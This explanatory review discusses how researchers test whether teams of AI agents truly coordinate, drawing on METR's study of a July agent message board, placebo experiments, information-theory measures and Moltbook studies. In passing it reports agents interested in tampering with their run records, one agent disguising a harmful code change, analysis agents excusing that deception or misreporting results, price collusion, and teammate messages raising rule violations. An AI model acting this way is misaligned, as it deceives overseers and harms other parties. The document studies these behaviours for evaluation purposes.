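Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, tested 260 combinations of task, model and team structure, keeping the prompts, tools and computation equal. An earlier version of the study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), gives the results by task. In financial analysis, which splits into separate parts, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. In web research, where agents can follow different leads at once, a team of equals scored 9.2% higher. In a planning game where each step had to fit the ones before it,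 every kind of team scored lower than a single agent, by 39 to 70%. The teams had to divide a fixed amount of computation among their members and use part of it for messages, which left less for the chain of reasoning that the game required.

People designed these teams, so the figures show which tasks suit a division of labour, but not whether agents would divide the work on their own. In the experiments with scattered documents, self-organised agents often failed to divide the work, even though it was easy to split up.

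The single agent's score was the best predictor of whether a team would help. Once one agent solved more than about 45% of a benchmark, adding others was unlikely to improve the result. This rule predicted the effect in 94% of further trials on two benchmarks for programming and computer tasks. Kim and colleagues present it as a practical guide, not a general law, and it applies less clearly when the team and the single agent have different budgets. On ProgramBench, Samway and colleagues found that teams that spent several times as much as the single agent made their largest gains on the easier tasks.

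A team also needs some way to recognise good work. Pappu and colleagues had ten outside models judge pairs of solutions, one right and one wrong, from each of eight benchmarks. The more reliably the judges picked the right solution on a benchmark, the more the team improved on its strongest member, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Eight benchmarks is a small sample, but the two software projects differed in the same way. The agents that wrote the compiler could test whether their changes worked, while those that built the fantasy game had no comparable way to test whether anyone would enjoy playing it.

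## How do researchers tell a working team from one that exists only in messages?

To tell whether agents are working as a team, researchers have to establish who wrote a message, whether another agent read it, what that agent did next, and whether it would have done the same anyway. The group's score and messages alone don't show whether teamwork produced the score. METR writes that agents on the July board "often talked and reasoned about their efforts as if they were highly coordinated", with teams, owners, deadlines and phases. Such talk may describe real teamwork, or it may be how models that have learned from human writing talk when they work near one another.

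### Who wrote the message?

Any agent on the July board could post under any name, so a dozen handles might have belonged to a dozen agents or to one. METR checked this by tracing messages to their writers. It drew 100 messages at random from July 7 to 13, leaving out files, and had an AI agent search all the transcripts for the action that had written each one. The search found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, METR believes it found the agent that wrote the message, or the script that posted it, but not the exact moment. (Its breakdown of the cases adds up to 101, so it probably counted one twice.)

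Three of the incomplete matches involved messages dated after the writer's transcript broke off. Two came from an agent whose container had reset. A reset returned an agent's memory to an earlier state but left its messages on the board, and this agent noted in its reasoning that it saw messages it did not remember sending. An agent can therefore keep the same handle but forget what it promised under it.

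Tracing messages to their writers also showed how much data was missing. With only about 285 transcripts, METR could find the writers of just 3 out of 15 messages about Hugging Face. With the larger set, it could account for 99 out of 100, and it concludes that the agents in this set produced "well over 95%" of the board's activity. That is plausible, but slightly more confident than the sample alone allows, since 99 out of 100 is compatible with a true share of about 94.6% to 99.8%.

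### Did another agent read it and act on it?

Agents cannot coordinate through a message that nobody reads, as the call for vetoes that expired after 40 seconds illustrates. In the simulated town with the Valentine's Day party, Park and colleagues could search 25 agents' memories for the conversation in which each had heard about the party. METR had to do a similar search of more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long.

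METR had GPT-5.6 Sol go through each transcript one context window at a time (the stretch of text a model can take in at once). In each window, the model picked out the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read. A message counted as read only if the agent did something with it beyond seeing it. The model also noted identifying details, which METR used to match each message read to the action that wrote it.

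The model then scored each read from 1 to 5 for how much the reader had changed what it was doing. To show which projects had the most influence at a given hour, METR squared these scores and added them up, so a 5 counted as 25 and a 1 as 1.

Suppose 30 agents read a greeting and barely react, scoring 1 each, while three agents read a useful piece of code and score 5, 5 and 4. Adding the plain scores gives the greeting 30 and the code 14. Squaring each score first gives the greeting 30 and the code 66. Squaring therefore keeps many trivial reactions from outweighing a message that redirected a few agents. It is still a judgement call, because the scale doesn't establish that a 5 is exactly 25 times as influential as a 1.

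Weighting messages by importance can considerably change a topic's measured share of the traffic. At 16:00 on July 11, a majority of the board's messages concerned Hugging Face, but the share was about 90% among messages METR's classifier rated very important.

The method recorded a read only when an agent did something with the message, so it cannot distinguish messages that agents saw and ignored from messages they never saw. It also found about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, far more than METR counted on the board itself. METR thinks most of the extra messages are ones that agents tried to post but couldn't.

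A message can only have caused a change that came after it, so researchers need to know when each action happened. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so METR used the moments when an agent happened to see a clock and estimated the times in between. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But the tests came disproportionately from stretches with many known times, and the worst estimate was about nine hours off. The times are accurate enough to follow most handovers, but often not to tell which of two agents had an idea first.

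### Messages replaced by placebos

An agent that changes course after reading a message might have done so anyway. An experimenter can check by replaying the same decision with a different message. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) reports such a test with teams of four agents. The agents received a real message from a teammate, a placebo in the same format, or nothing because the researchers hid the message. They could complete their tasks within the rules without any help, but real messages raised the rate of rule violations by 16.4 percentage points compared with the placebo and by 20.3 points compared with the hidden message. The 3.9-point difference between these figures suggests that even the placebo had a small effect. Each task was artificial and consisted of a single action, so the results don't apply to agents that work together for days.

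Messages can look far more useful than they are if researchers don't compare them with a placebo. In *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026), researchers gave an agent a helper's message about a different question. This changed 4 to 30% of the agent's answers, depending on the test, and some of the new answers happened to be right. The researchers then calculated the gain for an ideal judge that always picks the better of an agent's answers with and without a message. Changes with no relevant content produced a median of 76% of the gain that real messages seemed to offer.

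A message may also influence an agent because of who appears to have sent it. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) separates the effect of a message's content from that of its source by replaying a decision under seven conditions, including the partner's real message, the agent's own words presented as the partner's, unrelated text with and without the partner's label, and no message at all. The same method could show whether agents followed PHASEONE[big] because of its position or because its assignments made sense.

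Some systems let agents exchange internal numerical states instead of text. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) finds that a team's overall score does not show whether the receiving agent uses what the other agent sent. Its tests therefore separate the effect of receiving any message from the effect of the message's specific content, and check whether having a second agent helps.

### Copies that act alike

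Researchers who have only a record of past events cannot replay them, so they have to rule out the possibility that the agents acted alike without any contact, as copies of one model often do. In Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". They had a forum where they could have agreed on the name, although they had all started at the same moment. A writers' workshop gives clearer evidence of matching without contact. In several separate trials, agents that had received no guidance on subject matter titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

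Researchers can compare connected agents with unconnected copies that have the same model, prompt and task. If 60% of each group choose the same name, the connection doesn't explain the agreement. Abrahamsson and colleagues made this kind of comparison by replacing a shared store with private ones. Agents succeeded in 49 of 50 trials with the shared store and in none with private stores.

It can be hard to cut agents off from one another completely. Anthropic also had groups of three to eight agents compete as sellers with identical costs. With a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny, because a public listings board showed every seller's prices. The prices served as signals, much as ordinary software downloads revealed the July agents to one another.

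Some records contain details that similarity between the agents cannot explain. Two copies of a model may independently choose the same branch name, but one cannot know which checks the other has finished unless that information reaches it. PHASEONE[big], for example, skipped an inspection because PHASEONE10841's notes recorded it as done.

An agent's reasoning can also help researchers tell whether it copied an idea or reinvented it. METR used this reasoning to determine that one of the board's later mailboxes was a copy.

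### Shuffled records

If there is no unconnected group to compare with, researchers can create an artificial one by shuffling the record. Suppose agent A guesses 10, 30, 10, 30 over four rounds while agent B guesses 30, 10, 30, 10, so that their total is always 40. If we shift B's guesses by one round, the totals become 20, 60, 20, 60. Each agent still follows the same pattern, so the steady total must have depended on the relative timing of their guesses. Swapping A's and B's guesses within some rounds instead keeps the total at 40 but breaks each agent's consistent pattern.

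Researchers repeat the shuffle hundreds of times and compare the results with the real record. If the real record is more orderly than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. A common cause may still explain the order, though, because two agents that react to the same alarm will also fall out of step when researchers shift one of their records.

*Colosseum* (2026), a method for detecting collusion, uses problems with an explicit common goal, so it doesn't need shuffling. Researchers can then calculate how the group would have done if some members had acted differently, without rerunning the agents. They examine both the agents' conversation logs and their actions.

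### Measuring what agents know only together

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) combines shuffling with measures from information theory. In the experiment, ten agents each name a number from 0 to 50, and the total has to match a hidden target. They don't know how many agents there are or what the others guess. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Agents that all react alike will usually fail, because the total jumps by ten when each of them adds one. To reach a target of 203, some have to change their guesses while others keep theirs.

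The measures use mutual information, I(A; B), which is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Learning the result of a fair coin toss provides one bit. In the formulas below, X₁ is what agent 1 does in the current round, and a prime marks the next round.

The first measure is emergence capacity. It takes two agents at a time and breaks down what their current actions reveal about their next ones:

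I(X₁, X₂; X₁′, X₂′) = U₁ + U₂ + R + S

U₁ is information that only agent 1 supplies, and U₂ is information that only agent 2 supplies. R is redundant information, which each agent supplies on its own. S is synergy, the information available only from both agents together.

Suppose a staircase lamp has two switches and is lit when exactly one of them is up. In each round, agent 1 sets its switch at random, and agent 2 sets the other so that the lamp alternates between on and off. One switch's position doesn't help predict the next round, but the two positions together determine whether the lamp is lit now and therefore whether the switches will match next time. Here S is 1 bit and the other terms are 0. If two identical agents instead alternate their switches between up and down in step, either switch's position is enough to predict the next position of both, so R is 1 bit and S is 0.

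The second measure, the practical criterion, uses the group's result V, such as the state of the lamp or the error in the total:

E = I(V; V′) − [I(X₁; V′) + I(X₂; V′) + … + I(Xₙ; V′)]

E is the information that the current result gives about the next one, minus the information that each agent's action gives separately. For the alternating staircase lamp, E = 1 − (0 + 0) = 1. For the two copies, with a lamp that lights when both switches are up, E = 1 − (1 + 1) = −1. With ten such copies, E would be −9. A negative value does not rule out synergy, because the formula subtracts redundant information once for every agent.

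The last two measures look at groups of three:

I₃ = I(X₁, X₂, X₃; V′)

G₃ = I₃ − (the most that any two of the three reveal about V′)

If three agents together supply 0.7 bits about the next result and the best pair supplies 0.6, then G₃ is 0.1 and the third agent adds little. A high I₃ means the agents' behaviour is closely tied to the group's result.

### What the guessing game showed

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the first, agents got only the basic instructions. In the second, each agent also got a persona with a name, a profession and a character. In the third, agents got a persona and an instruction to consider what the other agents might guess. In the table, p is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.

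| Test | Basic instructions | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| I₃ above the shuffled records | No (p = 0.974) | No (p = 0.846) | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Synergy beyond that of simulated agents that don't coordinate | No (p = 0.999) | No (p = 0.896) | Yes (p = 0.025) |

Groups in all three conditions showed some synergy compared with shuffled records. But only the groups told to think about others had a positive I₃, and their G₃ was around zero, so looking at pairs of agents was enough to capture the pattern. For the strictest test, in the last row, Riedl simulated agents that each follow the feedback without regard to the others, and removed the synergy that this alone would produce. Only the groups told to think about others had any synergy left.

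This evidence is fragile. The last row uses guesses sorted into three size categories. When Riedl sorted them the same way but corrected only for trends over time, the outcome reversed, and the first two conditions passed while the third failed (p = 0.991). Riedl attributes this to sparse data. On the practical criterion, only about 3.5% of individual groups had results significant at the 5% level, fewer than chance should produce, although a test that combined all the groups was highly significant.

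Groups solved the task about equally often in all three conditions, so the structure didn't clearly improve their success. Synergy predicted success only in combination with redundancy. Riedl interprets this to mean that agents need both complementary roles and a common aim.

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose synergy as a general test of whether a group is more than the sum of its parts. They note that perfectly synchronised copies can supply only redundant information, so correlated behaviour alone would not pass. But the theory doesn't specify what counts as a part, a result or a time step, and a full breakdown becomes unmanageable with six or more variables. To apply the test to the July board, researchers would have to reduce the actions of 1,200 agents to a few categories.

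Agents can also score high without communicating, since those in the guessing game had no channel except the common feedback. A team whose agents deliberately repeat one another's checks can score low even though it is working, because the repetition produces redundancy.

### When AI agents analyse other agents

METR looked for structure in 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million board entries, mainly by using keyword rules and AI agents that read the material.

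The keyword rules are fast and consistent, but they sort messages by what the agents called them, judging mainly by the opening word, so an assignment that nobody carried out counts as much as one that started a project. They also flagged 351 messages as possibly sent by agents' scripts when the scoring program ran, and METR expects that most of these were false alarms. AI agents wrote most of the rules, and METR is not fully confident that the rules work as intended.

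METR used classifier sweeps to look for behaviour that a keyword search couldn't find. In each sweep, GPT-5.6 Sol searched every context window for examples of one described behaviour, explained each example and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated examples and a random selection, went back to some of the transcripts, and wrote a report. METR ran twelve of these sweeps over the full set.

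Two of the sweeps, which looked for team structures and large joint projects, are the most relevant to whether the teams were real. METR did not have time to read and use much of the output from either. Its account therefore describes how certain teams worked, but not how many teams the agents announced or what share of those ever did anything.

The sweeps that METR did examine made errors in both directions. A search for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which METR considers three to six genuine. Another sweep missed a case that METR already knew about. Results also varied with the wording of the question. Under a narrow reading, 20% or more of agents had a clear interest in tampering with the records of their runs, compared with around 50% under looser criteria.

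Other mistakes went unnoticed for some time. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a figure. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The more worrying tendency for judging teamwork is that the analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had made a harmful change to another company's code and given it an innocent description. The first analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the agent that made the change had approval from the board. The second analysis agent was treating a crowd of other agents as a body with the authority to approve things, a claim an analyst should test. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that the July agents ran on, so the analysis agents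 and the agents they studied may reason in similar ways.

METR's AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which people at METR only spot-checked. They sampled messages that the keyword rules had included and messages that the rules had left out. They also read transcript passages, most of which an analysis agent had selected. Spot checks are better at catching false accounts than at finding true ones the analyst missed.

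### What nine agents out of thirty can show

Small samples add uncertainty of their own. METR found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that led back to PHASEONE[big]. That is 30%, but another 30 agents would probably have given a different figure. Wilson's formula, a standard tool in statistics, gives the range of true shares that fit a sample reasonably well:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

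With p = 0.3, n = 30 and z = 1.96 (the value for 95% confidence), the range is about 17 to 48%. If the sample represents all 1,200 agents on the board, the true number could be from about 200 to 575. A sample of roughly 320 agents would be needed to narrow the range to five percentage points either side.

This interval covers only sampling error. If the analysis agents had wrongly reported a chain of assignments in two of the nine cases, the share would drop to 23%. METR also counted agents that had received an assignment, whether or not they carried it out.

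### A ladder of evidence

The table orders the tests from the weakest evidence of teamwork to the strongest. It applies them to the scoring experiment for which recruiters enlisted URI23816B, and to Moltbook, the public forum for agents.

| Rung | How to test it | URI23816B's experiment | Moltbook as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable identity | Trace messages to runs | Probably | Uncertain, since people can write through agents |
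| Message read | Match reads to writes | Yes | Often, since agents reply |
| Action changed | Replay the decision with a placebo, or examine what the reader did next | Yes | Disputed |
| Work divided | Show that agents did different parts of one job | Yes | No evidence |
| Result used | Find the result in another agent's later work | Yes | No evidence |
| Outcome beyond lone agents | Compare with unconnected agents | Yes | No joint outcome to compare |

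URI23816B's team reaches the top rung. Several agents helped to prepare the experiment, and later agents built on the result. Reaching that rung would normally require a comparison group, but this case doesn't need one because a lone agent's run would have ended before the result existed.

The evidence is weaker on the third rung, where METR had to rely on an AI-assisted reconstruction and could not replay the volunteer's decision without the messages. A team can also reach the top rung without being useful, as this one did while investigating a judge that did not exist.

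The board's first mailbox, in which nobody ever posted, did not get nearly as far.

Moltbook reaches only about the middle of the ladder. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, studied the site when it had more than two million registered agents. They converted each post into numbers that represent its meaning and tracked how these changed. The average content soon barely changed from day to day, while individual posts remained very different from one another. Agents barely adapted to feedback or to the agents they had dealt with, which Li and colleagues call "interaction without influence". No lasting leaders appeared, and when agents referred to influential figures, they often made the references up.

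*MoltNet* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about influence. It covers 148,000 agents over a month and finds that they posted more after receiving many upvotes and objected when others broke a community's norms. Hostile early posts also led to more conflict in the replies. Both studies can be right, because an agent may post more often or more angrily without changing what it writes about. But neither describes agents dividing up a job, so Moltbook as a whole fails at the third or fourth rung.

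*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) points out that a site like Moltbook can look more social than it is, because many agents may react to the same popular post without engaging with one another. Nobody gave the agents a common task, so their low place on the ladder isn't a failure. Small groups within the site may have done better.

### The sceptical case

A sceptic could accept that a few episodes pass and still doubt that the July agents formed teams in any important sense. Models learn from text full of project managers and deadlines, so they may use this vocabulary whenever they share a space. Most of the agents were copies with similar problems, so they would have tried many of the same things anyway. AI agents then turned these agents' messages into stories about coordinators and successors, and the investigators picked the most striking stories. The estimate of how many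 agents worked under PHASEONE[big] rests on nine cases, and the group never reached its main goal.

Much of this is right, but it does not explain the best-documented episodes. Similar agents may make similar attempts, but they cannot use a file that only one of them has. D replaced the missing file with its own copy only after B had gone silent, and B stopped writing to the file when it learned of this. The group's failure to reach its main goal is evidence that it was ineffective, but does not show that its members failed to coordinate.

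The sceptic's doubts about scale are harder to answer. Vivid cases show that some teams worked, but not that most assignments led to anything or that 1,200 agents acted as one organisation. A new experiment could address this by giving harmless tasks to three large groups of agents, each with a different message board: a normal one, one filled with messages about unrelated tasks, and one that agents can write to but not read. If the messages coordinate the agents, the group with the normal board should duplicate less work than either of the other two.

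### What public posts leave open

Outsiders usually have less evidence than METR did. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, for example, uses public posts, not the agents' transcripts. Such posts can show who appears to have answered whom and in what order, and what information was available at a given moment, but not how many agents were posting under those names.

Public posts can also make teamwork look stronger or weaker than it was. An agent may thank another for an answer it never uses, or copy an answer without mentioning it. The record of posts is incomplete too, because the wiki reliably preserved only edits longer than 64 characters. Some deleted text is permanently lost, and short replies were the most likely to disappear.

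OpenAI could settle some of these questions by comparing the posts with the answers that agents submitted. Wrong answers would be especially useful, because if an agent posted a wrong figure and others then submitted the same one, they may have copied it. But agents running the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, so OpenAI would have to check how often agents that never opened the wiki gave the same wrong answer.
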